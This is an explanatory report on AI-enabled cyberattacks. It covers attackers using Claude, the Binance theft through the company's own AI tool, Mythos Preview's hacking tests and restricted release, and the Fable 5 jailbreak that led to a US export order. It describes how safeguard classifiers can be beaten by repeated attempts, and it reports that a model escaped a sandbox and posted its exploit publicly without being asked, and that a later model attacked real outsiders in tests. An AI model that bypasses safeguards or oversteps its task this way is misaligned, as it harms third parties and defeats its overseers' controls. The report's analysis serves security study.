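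The attacker found victims partly by scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, so the list of targets is weaker evidence of intent than GTG-1002's. The ransom notes more than compensate, because an extortionist has to announce the theft to get paid, whereas a spy tries to go unnoticed. The victims therefore had the best evidence of motive themselves and could tell that the attacker meant harm without hearing it from Anthropic.

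Anthropic's two reports differ on how much this attacker decided. In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. In November, when it presented GTG-1002 as an escalation, Anthropic described the people in the earlier operations as "very much in the loop". Both descriptions may be accurate, since a person can direct an attack closely and still leave many choices to the model, but one should be careful about inferring a trend in autonomy from them. The extortion was deliberate either way, because the attacker wanted ransoms, even if a model set the amount.

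### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Constantin (2026) reports the findings of the company's investigation in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, on behalf of a company that didn't exist. After several rounds of interviews, they sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used this engineer's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.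 Nine days later they used stolen credentials to attack the service that signs transfers. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and others.

The attackers' actions show that this was deliberate, even without a record of the AI tool's activity. They invented an employer and held interviews for it. According to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), they then spent days swapping the money between currencies in thousands of transactions to hide where it came from. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies it.

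Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that most coverage has missed what was new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal points out that the novelty was the victim's AI, and that the attackers didn't need any of their own. The rest of the attack used a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and permissions that were too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. People have spent years asking what hackers could do with AI models, and much less time asking what they could do with the models that companies have already connected to their own systems. (Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but not an obvious one in this argument.)

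Segal is probably right about what the attack required, but the attackers may have used AI anyway. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. AI could plausibly help a fake recruiter with both. Outsiders usually can't tell whether attackers used AI, and their guesses can rest on very little evidence. After two cryptocurrency thefts in April 2026 that netted almost $600 million, an investigator at the forensics firm TRM Labs told the Miami Herald that AI had very likely helped, because the attacks were so much more sophisticated than earlier ones. Skilled people can also produce sophisticated attacks, so sophistication is weak evidence without a record from an AI provider or the attackers' machines.

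An AI tool's role in an attack also takes time to emerge. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance said it suspected an engineer's hijacked laptop, and it described the AI tool's role only in its fuller report four days later.

The danger a company's own AI tool poses to it depends less on the model's hacking skill than on what the tool can access. If the tool has wider access than the employee who uses it, anyone who hijacks that employee's computer gets the wider access too. The attacker may not need a jailbreak, since the requests come from a legitimate user's account and could look like ordinary work. A provider watching for misuse would have much less evidence than Anthropic had with GTG-1002, which had to explain to Claude why it was attacking other people's systems.

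### How much AI adds to real attacks

Comparing similar attackers with and without AI would be the best way to measure what AI adds, but nobody can run that experiment on criminals. Anthropic's 2026 reports contain counts and case studies instead.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each account did to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Most of them (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one hacked machine to others on the same network. So most attackers wanted help with preparation, and GTG-1002 was unusual in also giving Claude the work inside the victim's network.

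Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scoring at least medium rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts for which they had enough detail, so the rise may not hold for attackers in general.

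The score doesn't measure intent or damage. Because it is a sum, a beginner who accidentally produced a working computer worm could get a substantial score, and so could a criminal whose malware never reached a victim. The score is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate, but its rise from 33% to 56% is not a rise in successful attacks.

GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software the group had built around Claude, which let the model carry out a long series of steps and decide what to do next. The number of techniques an attacker knows used to be a reasonable sign of skill and resources, but it is now a poor one, since the median account in the study used 16.

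Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the harm an attacker does with AI beyond what they would have done without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. The September 2026 report describes how the political hacker with the stolen keys targeted 42 organisations, mostly in European politics and media, and broke into at least 14. It also describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic's investigators believe that campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

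They may be right, but they saw only the attackers who used AI. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, and warns that they aren't typical. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that what changed was mainly how much labour the attacks took, since none depended on an entirely new technique.

People made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. More autonomy didn't reliably mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

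All the hacking cases in the September report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. Evidence about hacking with the stronger models therefore comes mostly from tests rather than from real attacks by criminals and spies.

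## Claude Mythos Preview and the decision to restrict it

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic worried that attackers would use a public version to exploit flaws faster than software companies could fix them. It therefore gave the model to selected organisations first, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

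Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by its own judgement, without any rule requiring it to, and was free to reverse the decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it assesses and contains dangerous models, but the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, explains in a footnote that the restriction did not stem from this policy. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It withheld the model largely because the model was skilled at hacking.

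### Where the skill came from

Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on web pages collected with its own crawler, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Carlini and colleagues report that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to its strong coding and reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, almost never wrote a working exploit by itself, while Mythos Preview often did. A jump like this doesn't require special training in hacking, because a general improvement can sharply raise a model's success rate on tasks with many steps. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and every one has to work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01), while a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about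 two thirds (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). This calculation is simplified, since a model writing a real exploit can retry a step that failed.

"Explicitly" is a narrow word, though, because reinforcement learning on programming tasks can reward a model for finding bugs, which is also part of a hacker's job. Anthropic's description of the training doesn't list the tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training resembled security work.

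If Anthropic is right, a developer who only wants a good programming assistant will also get a capable hacking tool. That supports the claim that broad training produces dual-use tools, but it doesn't show that scraping was decisive, since Opus 4.6 had also learned from the web and could barely write exploits. Anthropic's explanation also means that a developer can't avoid the problem just by leaving hacking exercises out of the training. The developer has to decide afterwards who may use the model and for what, and its competitors will face the same decision once their models write code equally well.

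### What the tests measured

To break in through a software flaw, an attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit for it. Most of the tests measure only one of these skills well.

CyberGym is a set of 1,507 known flaws in real open-source programs. The model is given a general description of a flaw and must produce something that triggers it. With one attempt at each, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, according to the system card. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, from a later Anthropic system card. That cuts the gap from 16 percentage points to 9. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also treats scores on the test as close to the highest achievable, because some of the descriptions are too vague for any model to identify the right flaw. The flaws are also old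 and public, so a model's training data may include information about them.

Anthropic's Firefox test measures exploitation. Opus 4.6 had earlier found flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic sorted the resulting crashes into 50 groups, gave them to each model and asked it to turn one into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Each model made five attempts per group, or 250 in all. A model got full marks for complete control of the program and half marks for partial control.

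Mythos Preview had at least partial success in 84.0% of attempts, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6. It gained complete control in 72.4%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6, so the first comparison understates the difference that matters most to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues' counts match Mythos Preview's percentages, with 181 complete exploits and 29 partial ones in 250 attempts.

The test was easier than attacking a real browser because the target was only the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, without the sandbox and other defences that normally surround it. Nearly all the successful attempts relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did much better than the older models, but across both versions of the test it took complete control through only four distinct flaws. Opus 4.6 did so through one, unreliably. The 181 exploits therefore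 show that Mythos Preview could reliably exploit a small number of flaws.

Another of Anthropic's tests combines the two skills. Anthropic ran each model on about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused from 1 to 5, where 5 is complete control. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at level 3. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets, all fully up to date. Ten is a tiny share of 7,000, but an attacker may need only one if the software is widely used.

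The search for zero-days is the strongest evidence, because the model couldn't have memorised flaws that were previously unknown. The oldest one it found was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic believed the model had found thousands of serious flaws across many programs, but people had checked only some of them. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so the company couldn't publish the rest. Instead, it released cryptographic fingerprints of some unpublished findings, which will let outsiders confirm later that Anthropic already had them.

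### The UK government's evaluation

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an independent check by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also used two cyber ranges. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It never finished the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with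 industrial equipment.

A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Shah describes the model as having gained new capabilities, which is a little misleading. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had given this stronger version to its partners on 7 April, and some early tests had used a weaker, earlier one. AISI's first results therefore underestimated the model that companies were already using.

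In other respects the ranges made an attacker's work too easy. AISI gave the model access to the network, so it didn't have to break in. The ranges had no active defenders and little software for detecting intruders. The model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so a noisy attack that a real security team would stop in minutes scored as well as a quiet one. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI is now building tests with active defences.

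One result in the system card suggests that ordinary precautions still help. Outside testers found that the model could escape a sandbox that had known weaknesses or configuration errors. In a harder test, with a properly configured sandbox and up-to-date software, it found no new way to escape.

### Help for novices and for experts

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. If that is typical, the model could give a novice an ability that used to take years to learn. But Anthropic doesn't report how many engineers tried or how often they failed. The engineers were also professional programmers with plenty of computing power and expert colleagues nearby.

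Measuring how much the model helps novices would require giving the same task to two groups of beginners, only one of which had the model. Anthropic ran an uplift trial on virology for the same system card, but the card's cyber section contains only tests of the model working alone. Those tests come close to measuring what a user could get without contributing anything, so they are more informative about novices than about experts. But a novice would still have to choose a target, avoid getting caught and find a way to profit, and none of the tests covers that.

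The model helps experts mainly by saving them time. Carlini and colleagues write that turning a published flaw into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. The model completed one difficult case in under a day, for less than $2,000. An expert can also steer the model away from dead ends and recognise which of its results are useful, so tests of the model working alone probably underestimate what an expert could do with it.

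### Who got access

Project Glasswing began with Anthropic and eleven other organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

The case for restricting the model is that it gives defenders a head start. At first, attackers have an advantage because they can use a new flaw immediately, while defenders have to write a repair, test it and get millions of users to install it. Carlini and colleagues expect that such models will eventually help defenders more, as happened with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for finding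 bugs before release.

Partners were allowed to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor for suspicious requests but didn't block them, because defenders also need to ask for exploits. Preventing misuse therefore depended mostly on vetting partners. If someone had stolen a partner's login, as attackers had stolen other Claude customers' keys, they could have gotten answers to dangerous requests until somebody noticed.

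Choosing who may use a model also does nothing about overreach. During an internal test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from its sandbox and send the researcher a message. It did both, and the researcher received the email while eating a sandwich in a park. But the model also posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked for. People wanted the escape but not the posts, so only the posts were accidental overreach. (The later Mythos 5 went further in tests, attacking real outsiders.)

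### Objections to the restriction

Some critics think the restriction was pointless because other models can find the same flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence if the models were given only short pieces of code, because recognising a flaw there is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. Evidence from curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, also supports the critics' view. Its maintainers received five reports from Mythos Preview, of which one identified a minor flaw and four were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

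Epoch AI found that flaws rated high or critical at 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Despite this rise, Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than older models at finding flaws, because Anthropic was also paying for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

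Epoch AI is much more confident that Mythos Preview is ahead at developing exploits than at finding flaws. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some people had considered equally capable, was about three months ahead. The objection to withholding Mythos Preview is therefore strong if the concern is finding flaws, but weak if the concern is turning them into working attacks.

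These figures also suggest that other developers will match Mythos Preview's exploits in about seven months if they only keep to the trend. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, so a seven-month lead is long enough for one round of repairs and some time to install them, but not for replacing old equipment that nobody updates.

Another objection is that Anthropic chose which companies would benefit. Its partners include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller competitors had to do without the model. Anthropic replies that the partners' systems make up a large part of what everyone else depends on, so repairs to Windows or Linux protect people who never use Mythos Preview. This is a good argument for including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but a weaker one for including a bank. The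 repairs also protect only those who install them. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview could write exploits from that kind of information. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better home for the project, which would at least take the choice of beneficiaries away from a company that sells the model.

Defenders outside the programme could still use the models on general sale. Carlini and colleagues advised them to start with those, because Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere the team looked. These models are more useful for finding flaws than for deciding which to fix first, since a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw matters. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in an open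 letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. That warning strengthens the case for giving the best tools to defenders such as a hospital's security team.

Anthropic has since moved towards wider access. In October 2026 it opened a three-tier programme that lets security professionals apply for its most capable models with fewer blocks, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers. The general public can use Claude Fable 5 and its successors, which have stricter safeguards. Similarly, OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Tiered access answers much of the complaint about favouritism, but it requires vetting far more people and gives attackers more approved accounts to steal.

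### The dispute over cryptography research

Restricting a model is one way to gain time. A more drastic option, stopping the research that reveals what a model can do, became public in December 2026.

The research concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because the world is replacing its older encryption methods, and it is better to find weaknesses in the replacements before everyone adopts them.

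The later findings were more worrying because they concerned cryptography already in use. On 2 December the US government announced that American AI companies had disclosed such discoveries. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government communications, urged a faster move to newer methods, known as post-quantum cryptography. Officials disagreed about how serious the threat was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that three agencies jointly stated they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA described a significant one in a separate notice.

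The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The report relied on people familiar with the matter, and nobody involved had publicly confirmed it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, and adds that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. It says the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

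In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed the discoveries but announced no pause. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and declined to publish their methods. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027.

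Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had argued for much the same approach the day before. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes being cautious about disclosing discoveries from slowing down research. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. No one can assume, either, that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on whose products people buy.

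The officials' worry about theft is still reasonable, because a spy can steal an attack only once someone has worked it out. A weakness in the mathematics is also harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw, because every system that uses the method has to switch to another one, which can take years. Messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded would stay vulnerable even after the switch.

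Whether a pause would help depends mainly on how soon others would make the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that the discoveries weren't just one team's luck. That supports Goldwasser, but both companies have more capable models than most of their rivals, so a less advanced laboratory might need considerably longer. The case for keeping the methods secret is stronger than the case for a pause, because secrecy makes the attacks harder to copy while still letting defenders learn which systems they need to replace.

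## Claude Fable 5, its jailbreak and the US government's order

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. It relied on safeguards to stop people from using the model to hack. Within two days, people outside the company reported getting past those safeguards. The day after that, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone.

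### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks the safeguards against hacking, and at first only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

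Outside testers had tried to break these safeguards before the release. Testers who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none of them.

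Anthropic warned at launch that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It wanted to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did much damage. To help with this, it began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, which some customers disliked.

### Missed attacks and blocked defenders

A classifier estimates how dangerous a request is and blocks it if the estimate passes a threshold. Attackers and defenders often ask for the same things, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests about security, of which 100 come from attackers and 99,900 from defenders. With invented but plausible error rates, two thresholds might work out like this:

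| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Attackers' requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Defenders' requests wrongly blocked | 1,998 (2%) | 9,990 (10%) |

The strict threshold stops nine more requests from attackers but also blocks 7,992 more from defenders, or 888 for each extra attack request it stops. That is justified if answering a missed request could shut down a hospital, but not if the answer would only tell the attacker something that a free tool also reveals.

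Even the strict threshold won't stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A provider that monitors its traffic can ban the account long before the hundredth attempt, so a classifier works much better with monitoring.

Anthropic chose a strict threshold for Fable 5. In a later description of the classifiers, Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories:

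- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, mostly help attackers. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses include writing exploits and finding flaws that other available models can't find. Professionals do this work too, but the classifiers should block it until Anthropic can check who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can also find. The classifiers let many of these requests through but block a large fraction.
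- Benign uses, such as debugging and repairing known flaws, should get through, although the classifiers block some by mistake.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a "safety margin". A user who gets slightly past the classifier has then probably only got an answer to a harmless request. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

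### Two reports of a jailbreak

Two separate claims circulated in the days after the release, and some later accounts treat them as one. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, made the first and posted screenshots as evidence. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, writes that Fable 5 was jailbroken within two days and gave answers about explosives and dangerous chemistry. Pliny also claimed to have obtained cybersecurity information.

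Anthropic disputed this. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company found Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic added that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. If that is right, Pliny got past one safeguard but got little practical help. By contrast, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks "within days".

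The second claim, which led to the government's order, came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers in new code. The researchers therefore didn't show that the jailbroken model could find unknown flaws in real software.

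Anthropic then tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the Amazon jailbreak gave attackers no practical help that they couldn't already get from other models.

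Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though, and the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers asked for. They used flaws that weaker models could find, so the results can't show whether the jailbreak would also have released the skills that set Fable 5 apart. Anthropic states that the jailbreak exposed no such skills, but it doesn't describe a test on much harder flaws, which would be needed to find out.

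The exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss than the rest of the report. Anthropic called everything in the report routine defensive work, though its own list classes writing exploits as high-risk. Moussouris describes the code as scripts for testing whether a repair works, which defenders need. But a script that tests whether a flaw has been fixed may also show how to trigger it in an unrepaired program.

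### The order of 12 June

The order came about partly by chance. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that other companies' models were a concern too.

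The two sides disagree about what happened the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also quotes a person familiar with the government's thinking, who accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and thought the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

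At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

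The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply but disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

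The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which could be used for hacking without a jailbreak because Anthropic had deliberately removed the relevant safeguards. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list for Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court, after the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models.

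### Whether using a model is an export

US export law requires companies to get a licence before sending certain technology abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it, without first publishing a rule. Lutnick used this power, citing a law on emerging technology and a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China.

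Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation fits the order badly, because the order applied to nearly all foreigners. A larger difficulty is that Fable 5's users never receive the model. They send a request and get an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that merely having potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release. The government could reply that foreigners can use a model's answers to train a copy. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule exempts that version.

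Rozenshtein (2026) considers the order at least legally plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. That would justify controlling such answers, but to justify cutting off all foreigners, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block such answers, which was the point in dispute.

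Four members of Congress asked Lutnick what factual basis there was for finding a risk of military-intelligence use and whether other public models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

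The order made Fable 5 a controlled item, which is different from finding that somebody had used it as a weapon. Governments control advanced chips and machine tools because of what buyers might do with them, and can require a licence even if no attack has occurred. David Sacks, a White House adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", but that was a claim about what the model could do. The Amazon researchers were testing a product, and neither they nor the model attacked anyone's computer. The case is therefore evidence about how well a set of safeguards worked, rather than an example of deliberate misuse or accidental overreach.

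### How much one jailbreak proves

Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because the model was too dangerous for the public, and it justified releasing Fable 5 by the strength of the new safeguards. The case against the company is that if researchers could get past those safeguards within two days, so might a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, which would have more time and would not report the result. An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, and can share it. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal one.

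Anthropic's defenders reply that every developer's safeguards fail this test. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reports that testers broke every system they tried, but that the time they needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Counting any jailbreak as a failure would hide that improvement, and Anthropic argued that it would also stop every developer from releasing new models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports a similar view. It tested both models with automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests, and they resisted most but not all of the attacks.

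Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions. They argued that other leading models had the same problem and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. An administration official had told Axios that other models didn't count as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. These positions can both be true, since Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals if its safeguards failed completely, but those rivals could also produce what the Amazon researchers got from it.

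A jailbreak is therefore strong evidence against a model's safeguards only if it gives people something harmful that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The Amazon report doesn't meet that standard. The 2025 espionage campaign is much better evidence that safeguards were inadequate, because it led to real break-ins. But the Amazon report did show that Fable 5's classifiers could miss requests they were meant to block, and it was reasonable for officials to ask what else might get through.

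Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, with help from its Glasswing partners. It covers how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The combined level runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is level 0 regardless of its other ratings, so by Anthropic's account the Amazon jailbreak would be level 0.

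Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021. This would have been serious at the time, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but less useful for judging the overall danger, since ratings will also fall as freely available models get better at attacks.

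### Fable 5's return and its successors

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick first restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Four days later, on 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. DW reported that by then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

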